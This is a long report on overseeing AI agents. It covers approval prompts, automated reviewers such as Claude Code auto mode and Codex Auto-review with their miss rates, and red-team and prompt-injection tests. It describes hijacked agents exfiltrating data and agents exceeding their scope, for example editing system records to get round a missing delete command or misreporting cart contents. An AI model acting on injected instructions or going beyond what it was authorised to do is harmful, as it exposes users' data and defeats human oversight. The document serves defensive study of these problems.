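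**Ease of checking.** Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the agent's claim. An alert raised the rate at which people noticed the sabotaged web search from 9.8% to 50%, but for the manipulated travel prices the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The content of the approval screen presumably also affects how hard it is to check a claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with designing approval around an action's consequences.

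A company can measure its own reviewers by planting harmless test cases in their normal work, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues include this kind of monitoring of oversight quality among their solutions. If reviewers refuse all of 20 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that their catch rate for requests of that kind is at least 86%. If they refuse only three, the company knows not to rely on them as its only protection. Reviewers who learn their results also get feedback that ordinary approval work rarely provides, and the tests make requests that appear dangerous slightly more common.

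Such a test measures only how reviewers handle the kinds of request the company thought to plant. A reviewer who refuses every fraudulent request to change bank details may still approve a familiar script that contains a harmful command. The tests also need to arrive at realistic times, including late in a long shift, because a reviewer who scores well on Monday morning may not do so on Friday afternoon.

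## Can an automated reviewer take the human's place?

An automated reviewer stops many more plainly dangerous commands than people clicking through approval prompts do. It does much worse when the danger depends on something nobody wrote down, such as whose files the agent is about to delete. Most of the public evidence concerns Claude Code's auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

A tool call passes through up to three steps.

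1. Claude Code compares the call with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and with the user's own rules. A call that matches an allow rule runs at once. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run, such as the Python rules many users had written, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.
2. The agent may create and edit files inside the project folder without review. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits through version control, the software that records changes to a project. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now makes an exception for certain protected files.
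3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that answers "allow" or "block". This includes shell commands that change something, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The call runs if the classifier allows it. Otherwise, the classifier considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides whether the call runs.

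The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including sending internal data outside the company and switching off logging. Anything the agent chose on its own also counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) has not agreed to a mass deletion.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the person, but in an unattended run nobody is there to take over. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs at those thresholds. It now lets them continue without the blocked action. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ruining an overnight job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more chances to find a command that the reviewer allows.

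### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Claude Code removes the agent's own comments and all tool output from a session before passing it to the classifier, leaving mostly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. An agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier, and Anthropic wants the classifier to evaluate the action without that argument.

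Tool results are a risk because they can include an attacker's text. For example, a web page might contain instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier's input excludes the page but includes the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user never requested. A separate filter scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's comments and the tool results made it do worse on overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user wanted. It missed the fewest of these actions when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

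Withholding tool results also hides useful facts from the classifier. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge such cancellations under clear written rules. The models missed 60% of the forbidden ones without tool results and 4% with them.

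### The first error rates

Anthropic published its first figures in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. At 0.4%, a session with 100 such calls has about a one in three chance of at least one mistaken block, and the only consequence is usually a retry.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

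Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions (17%), so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 9.4% to 29.7% at 95% confidence.

That range accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 actions from cases that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that went unnoticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

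In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Later tests of auto mode

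Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly in response to a two-week pilot with Apollo Research. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

Apollo retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the unseen attacks and those Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is credible because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the unseen attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

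Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates of its own. It lists several problems for developers of automated reviewers, including deciding what counts as a user's authorisation and whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or when it takes effect.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, though the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

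Users chose their own mode, which could distort the comparison, and so could the way sessions were flagged. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If a blocked command can trigger one, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which the harm never happened. These percentages also don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user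 after the other three.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more information than auto mode's classifier has, but also makes it easier for hostile text to reach it. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories of attack. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

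Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved themselves. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that people would approve. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because some of those employees may have been approving requests by reflex.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

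The result reflects the agents more than their reviewers. Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without safeguards, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access to the computer, 19.03% of the attacks on it succeeded. Auto-review, which also restores the sandbox, cut that rate by more than two thirds.

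Several features of the test limit the comparison between the two companies:

- It used the versions available on July 17, 2026. OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.
- Both agents used a simple browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.
- The attacks' designers had tuned them against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models under test.

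Zero successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if all the attempts were independent. Ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, so the true rate could be higher than that.

Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attack past auto mode, by his account 80% of the time. Willison also reports that in a few runs auto mode then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malicious program. The attack didn't rely on the agent obeying hidden instructions, so it doesn't strictly contradict the Trajectory Labs result, though that difference matters little to a company whose data has been stolen.

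### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent researchers have tested auto mode on a different problem: vague requests from ordinary users. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 everyday tasks for people who run software systems, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but deliberately left open how far the agent could go.

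The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the excessive ones (95% interval: 74% to 87%). Of all the actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. This exemption did the most harm in the cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions. When the usual deletion command wasn't available, the agent got the same result by editing the files where the system kept its records.

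Version control can restore an edited file once somebody notices the problem, but by then other software may have acted on the change.

Sending those edits to the classifier would not have solved the problem either. Of the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous.

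In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and to a third agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. None of the reviewers blocked these actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The Claude Code figure is rough because it is based on 24 actions, and repeated reviews of the same 24 produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

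Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or any tool result. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but didn't mention that colleagues' files were off limits, so neither the agent nor the reviewer had this information. Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of what the agent was allowed to touch and resubmitted the same actions.

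| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents had the statement of limits from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these limits from the test's answer key, but real users would have to write their own and might forget one. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found a similar dependence in *Overeager Coding Agents*, where removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

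A stronger reviewing model was not a substitute for stated limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### The case for replacing the person

The strongest argument for an automated reviewer is that the people it replaces are often barely reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6%. Its catch rate also stayed flat as sessions grew longer. A company can't retrain a million users in a day, but it can test an automated reviewer thousands of times, correct a weakness and give every user the improved version the same day, as Anthropic did after Apollo's pilot.

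Many users had also switched off their prompts, so almost any reviewer is an improvement for them. Anthropic describes one of its own sessions in which auto mode flagged commands that an agent with no reviewer would have run. The commands would have stopped processes across about 2,000 running units of software and taken down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.

Independent evidence that auto mode is better than no approval step is more modest. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. But agents also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode (44.0%) than with no approval step (57.4%). The two setups ran in different software, and neither used Anthropic's models, so these gaps are only a rough guide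 to what a Claude Code user would see.

In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a program that the command started. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. In one, the user asked for a database update by its usual name, and the command also deleted three tables. A person shown only that command would probably have approved it too.

### What a person may know that the reviewer doesn't

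Replacing the person is harder to justify when the automated reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Both rely on the user's request, so a gap in it can mislead both. By default, Claude Code uses Claude models for both the agent and the reviewer, and in Yang and colleagues' test Qwen Code used the same model for both roles. A reviewer may stop 89% of plainly dangerous commands but fewer than half of the excessive actions that follow from a vague request. The lower rate is the relevant one for an agent whose mistakes are mostly excessive actions of this kind.

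The user who wrote the request often knows what it left out. An engineer who sees a colleague's name on a file may refuse to let the agent delete it, even though the request never mentioned ownership. This only helps if the approval prompt shows the name and the engineer reads it. The stress tests included no human reviewers, so they can't show how often people would have caught these actions.

A flaw in an automated reviewer can also expose every company that uses it. An attacker can subscribe to Claude Code, practise against its classifier in private and then use whatever works on other customers. It is harder to practise against a company's own clerks. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy, which lets outside experts find faults but also lets attackers study it.

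The most favourable figures come from companies that sell these reviewers. Apollo and Trajectory Labs are separate from Anthropic, but Anthropic arranged their tests and published the error rates. Willison wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists prompt injection. The independent tests so far give much worse figures, though mostly on tasks that researchers designed to be difficult.

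Automated review is also weak on accountability. A manager who approves a payment can explain the decision later and answer for it. Most of auto mode's approvals come from its fast first stage, which gives no reasons, so someone investigating a harmful command may find only a one-word answer. The user never saw the command, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but the company that deployed the agent still has to explain to its customers what happened.

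Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In its August announcement, it kept the reservation about high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code still starts in manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

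A user can follow that advice and keep auto mode on by adding a rule that requires a prompt before particular commands, such as those that publish code. Telling the agent in conversation to "wait until I review before deploying" is less reliable. The classifier treats the message as a reason to block deployments, but Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation, and the classifier would then no longer have that reason to block them.

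## What should a reviewer be shown, and when?

A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss a violation that is visible only across several actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

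*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses the term "cumulative violation" for a violation that becomes visible only when someone connects a request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Paying closer attention to an ordinary approval prompt therefore doesn't help a reviewer catch a cumulative violation.

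### Four screens for the same decision

The November 2026 study compared four approval screens to find what helps reviewers. It recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent working on email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments, or inputs to the tool, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps to the pending action and stated their combined consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the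 approved auditor, but left the reviewer to judge whether that broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

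Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising that information is less certain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

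People also decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log, so it may be worth having even if it doesn't help them catch more violations. Compared with the plain prompt, however, the statement doubled the decision time, and people refused seven more of the 120 legitimate requests. Those refusals would matter more at work, where nearly all requests are legitimate, than in the test, where half were unsafe.

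One sentence may also be too short for some histories. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whichever screen they saw. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

### The software behind the statement

The study's participants saw correct consequence statements. In real use, software has to work out the consequences, and it won't show the reviewer any violation it misses.

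The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call, with its actual inputs and effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which sources. If the agent reads three documents and writes a fourth, the monitor treats the fourth as possibly containing material from all three. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

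In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. It found 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Blocking every "violation" and "unknown" cut the share of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% with one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both agents used small, older models that attackers could fool easily, so the rates before blocking are weak evidence about current products.

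These results depend on the monitor having a complete record of what the agent does. With only part of the record, it detected 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns reduced completion of legitimate work to 76.7%. The researchers propose sending unknowns to a person instead, with a note of the missing evidence. A reviewer might know where a file came from even if the software has no record of it.

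### What belongs on the screen

The screen should quote the user's original restriction, such as "summary totals only", because a general warning that an action is "sensitive" is not enough. The reviewer may have forgotten the restriction by the twelfth step or may not be the person who wrote it. The software monitor also performed worse without the user's restrictions, with its detection of cumulative violations falling to 37.5% and its false alerts rising to 12.5%.

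The tool, file and recipient shown to a reviewer should come from the software that will carry out the request, not from the agent's account of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web agent for tasks such as ordering pizza. In one order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that approval screens can misdescribe actions, so that a user approves one thing and the agent does another.

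Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. Deleting a file that has a backup is a different decision from deleting the only copy, even if the command is the same. In their survey, 31.8% of respondents focused on the file named in a request and 25.2% on the command or title, so recovery information should probably appear beside those details rather than behind a link.

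A reviewer should be able to view the steps behind a statement of an action's consequences and see where the record has gaps. Otherwise the statement becomes another automated output that reviewers accept without checking. The four-screen study didn't test what people do when the statement is wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations). In the four-screen study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence statement than with the log. The tasks differed and both samples were small, so a company can't assume that a clearer screen will make its reviewers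 appropriately cautious.

A tidy diagram of the agent's process may even mislead reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three earlier designs, and people found errors least often with the flowchart. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

An approval screen could offer answers other than yes and no, so that a reviewer can distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't do anything that needs this password". After one of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, reports that some products, including the coding agent Devin, let reviewers attach comments or changes to an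 approval.

### Approving one action, once

An accurate screen is useful only if software also checks that the approved action is the one that runs, as in *Guarded Commits*. *Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for controlling agents, does this with single-use permits, each for one operation with exact inputs. Even a failed attempt uses up the permit, so a retry needs a new one. The paper proves that every protected call consumes a matching, unused permit issued during the same task. The proof can't guarantee that the person who issued the permit understood the request.

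*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a related method for business software. When a request needs approval, the system saves the complete tool call and later resumes from that copy, so the inputs can't change while the request waits. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime.

The facts behind a saved request can change before anyone approves it. Suppose an agent asks on Friday to pay a supplier, the supplier reports on Saturday that criminals have taken over its bank account, and a manager approves the saved request on Monday. The payment matches what the manager saw, but it is no longer safe. Approvals should therefore expire, and the software should recheck the facts behind an old request before it acts.

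In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose permissions that specify how long they last, as well as which tools, resources and input ranges they cover. How long a permission should last depends on the action. Approval of a bank transfer might last ten minutes, while permission to read a project folder might last until the task ends.

Existing products can be much looser about permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, it found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once granted. New sessions started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it. The paper also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, only six of which clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

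With exact approvals, ten emails need ten separate approvals, so a company that adopts this system has to be selective about which actions require approval.

### Which actions need approval

Two of the most useful criteria are whether someone can undo an action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses both to sort actions. Software first blocks what the rules forbid, then runs low-risk actions without asking, and sends everything else to a person. For the invoice agent, the rules might look like this:

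| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Draft a reply: run without asking | Suspend all supplier payments: ask, except in an emergency |
| **Hard to undo** | Send a routine receipt: run, and check a sample | Pay a new bank account: always ask |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can read logs and documentation freely. At the default setting, submitting a computation always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. This separation is sensible because users who are tired of trivial prompts can turn them off and still be asked before a computation is submitted.

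A third criterion, after reversibility and harm, is whether the agent has read untrusted material, since an action that looks harmless may still serve an attacker. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels the data an agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and applies the untrusted label to anything derived from untrusted data. A payment can proceed if the agent decides on it using only the user's request and the company's own records, but it needs a person's approval if the agent has first read a stranger's email. Other labels record who may see a document, and the software can use them to check the recipients before the agent sends it.

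On a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Basic labels cut that to 32.4. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model cut it to 18.8, and making that model plan around the rules cut it to about 17. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24.3% to 59.1%.

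The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a source. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where one endorsement of the email replaces ten separate approvals. However, an attacker can gain more from one careless endorsement than from one careless approval, because an eleventh task hidden in the email would also be trusted. Endorsement is therefore safer for a short message that the user reads in full than for a 60-page attachment.

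No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve the legitimate requests and stop the attacks. They also note that labels don't protect against the agent's own misunderstandings. An agent that has read only its user's instructions can still delete the wrong folder, so irreversible actions need approval even when all the data is trusted.

A company also can't simply block every action that the labels don't clear. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, asks for approval only when an action would create an unsafe flow of information. Denying all of those requests cut the share of tasks that the agent completed from 88.2% to 58.8% on office-type tasks and from 67.8% to 61.8% on a set of command-line tasks. Some legitimate work requires a step that a fixed rule would forbid but a person can allow.

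### At the plan as well as the action

Plan approval is still useful when reviewers also check single actions, because a plan shows the intended scope of the agent's work. People also seem more willing to challenge plans than single actions, as Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. Plan approval is a good time to write down limits such as "totals only" or "leave colleagues' files alone", which later screens can display and software can check.

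Long tasks may need further checks between the plan and the finished work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time lost when an early mistake spoils everything after it. They tested the model's timing with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

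The model is designed to save time, and it is based on the assumption that someone can redo the work after a mistake. That holds for a badly formatted spreadsheet but not for a bank transfer, which needs a check immediately before it happens, regardless of when the other checks are scheduled.

### Asking often and being read

Each additional approval prompt lets reviewers check another action but leaves them less attention for the others. If s is the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt and h is the share of those that reviewers catch, reviewers stop s × h of all dangerous actions. Suppose reviewers catch 15% when the agent asks about every action and 60% when it asks about one in ten. Asking selectively then stops more dangerous actions as long as that tenth contains over a quarter of them. Attackers will look for actions that don't trigger a prompt, which lowers s, so the company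 has to keep revising the list of actions that do.

Reviewers also have limited time. A reviewer with half an hour a day for approvals can spend 4.5 seconds on each of 400 requests. At the 33-second median for the consequence statement, they can review only 54 requests in that time.

But asking less often doesn't guarantee more careful answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing the user's trip. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

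The people with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Their rules settled other actions automatically, and with those included, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, against 40% in the other group. Yan's results don't show which feature of the design caused this, and some of the people with rules joined after random assignment had ended. A day of 18 prompts is also too short to show much approval fatigue, the problem that fewer prompts should help most. Not every excessive action was harmful, since most people in both groups allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight.

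Part of the answer may be to let reviewers make some decisions before the agent starts work. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting. For private information, the 23 people who chose "ask" later approved 32 of 46 attempts to read bank transactions or personal messages. The ten who chose "never" blocked all 20 attempts without seeing a prompt. These ten may have been more cautious to begin with, but their protection did not depend on how carefully they read a prompt.

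## Which technical limits make fewer approvals safer?

Software can enforce limits on an agent whether or not anyone is watching, as it did for the people in Yan's study who chose "never". Some limits stop harmful actions, and others reduce the damage such actions do. All of them have drawbacks, usually setup work or legitimate tasks that the agent can no longer finish.

| Limit | Part of exposure it reduces | Main cost |
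|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The harmful actions open to a hijacked agent | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen login works | Long jobs need renewals |
| Sandbox | The files and internet addresses within reach | Setup, and exceptions for work that needs outside access |
| Deterministic policy check | The share of harmful tool calls that run | Writing the rules, and blocked legitimate work |
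| Tracking of untrusted data | The share of attacks that can steer an action | Fewer finished tasks and more computing |
| Spending and rate caps | The damage per hour or day | Delays at busy times |
| Ability to undo | The damage that lasts | Storage, and waiting periods before actions become final |

### Access, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its present task needs. The invoice agent needs to read supplier records to match an invoice, but not to edit bank details. If its login can't edit them, the hidden text in the fake Harlow invoice can't lead the agent to change the account number, even at night when no clerk is working. Sharma and Shah also propose that the software refuse any tool call whose permission is unclear. Under that rule, forgetting to grant a permission stops legitimate work, so companies are often tempted to grant too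 much access.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The publishing token that Cline failed to cancel still worked about a week later, whereas a one-hour token would have expired. But a hijacked agent sending out 30 records a minute could still send 1,800 in an hour.

It is safer not to give the agent the real credential. In the cloud version of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent holds a substitute credential that works only with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and GitHub. The proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch, and then adds the real credential. The company has to protect the proxy because an attacker who takes it over gets the real credentials.

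Anthropic's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which folders the agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach. The same limits apply to any program those commands start. A sandbox has to limit both files and network access, because a hijacked agent could send out login keys for other computers if the network were open, or alter the system and escape the sandbox if it had open access to files.

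In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, but the company gives no figure for harmful actions prevented. It also writes that a sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection, but its documentation is more cautious. The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Any permitted network connection can also leak data that the agent can read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, which lets a hijacked agent put confidential data in a plausible message.

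### Fixed rules, caps and undo

A deterministic policy check is ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It can examine details that a sandbox does not check, such as the recipient of an email. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four such checks on 33 attack variants. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple input checks let 18 through, and more careful input checks let 6 through. Task-bound permissions, which allow only the actions the user's request calls for, let one through.

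Attackers get past the simpler checks with small tricks. For example, a rule that accepts any email address ending in "harlow.com" also accepts one at "notharlow.com".

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A language model writes Progent's rules, and ordinary code enforces them. With a small open model as the agent, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. However, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. An attack that tried to trick the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the researchers tried only one such attack, and they work for a company that builds tools of this type.

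Spending and rate caps don't depend on recognising an attack. The most an attacker can take is

cap per day × days until someone notices

A cap of €10,000 a day on payments to new accounts limits the loss to about €10,000 if payments are reconciled daily, or about €300,000 if they are reconciled monthly. An attacker who knows the cap will stay just below it, so a cap works best with frequent checks. Sharma and Shah propose a budget and a rate limit for every tool, though they haven't tested their design.

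For a tool call that nobody can cancel, a workflow could record a compensating action, such as a request to return a payment. Undoing an action also requires that the agent can't destroy the means of recovery, so an agent that can delete files shouldn't be able to delete the backups.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company with many agents needs a quick way to tell which ones can safely run without supervision. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes one for as long as nobody can reliably detect prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

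- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three has to have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

In Meta's example, an attacker sends an email assistant a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. This attack requires all three properties. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without access to real private data, for instance in a test environment. To restrict C, the developer can allow new messages only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

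The rule also covers less obvious leaks. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web and holds private data, so it may open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it builds itself. This would prevent it from leaking a customer's account number hidden in an address.

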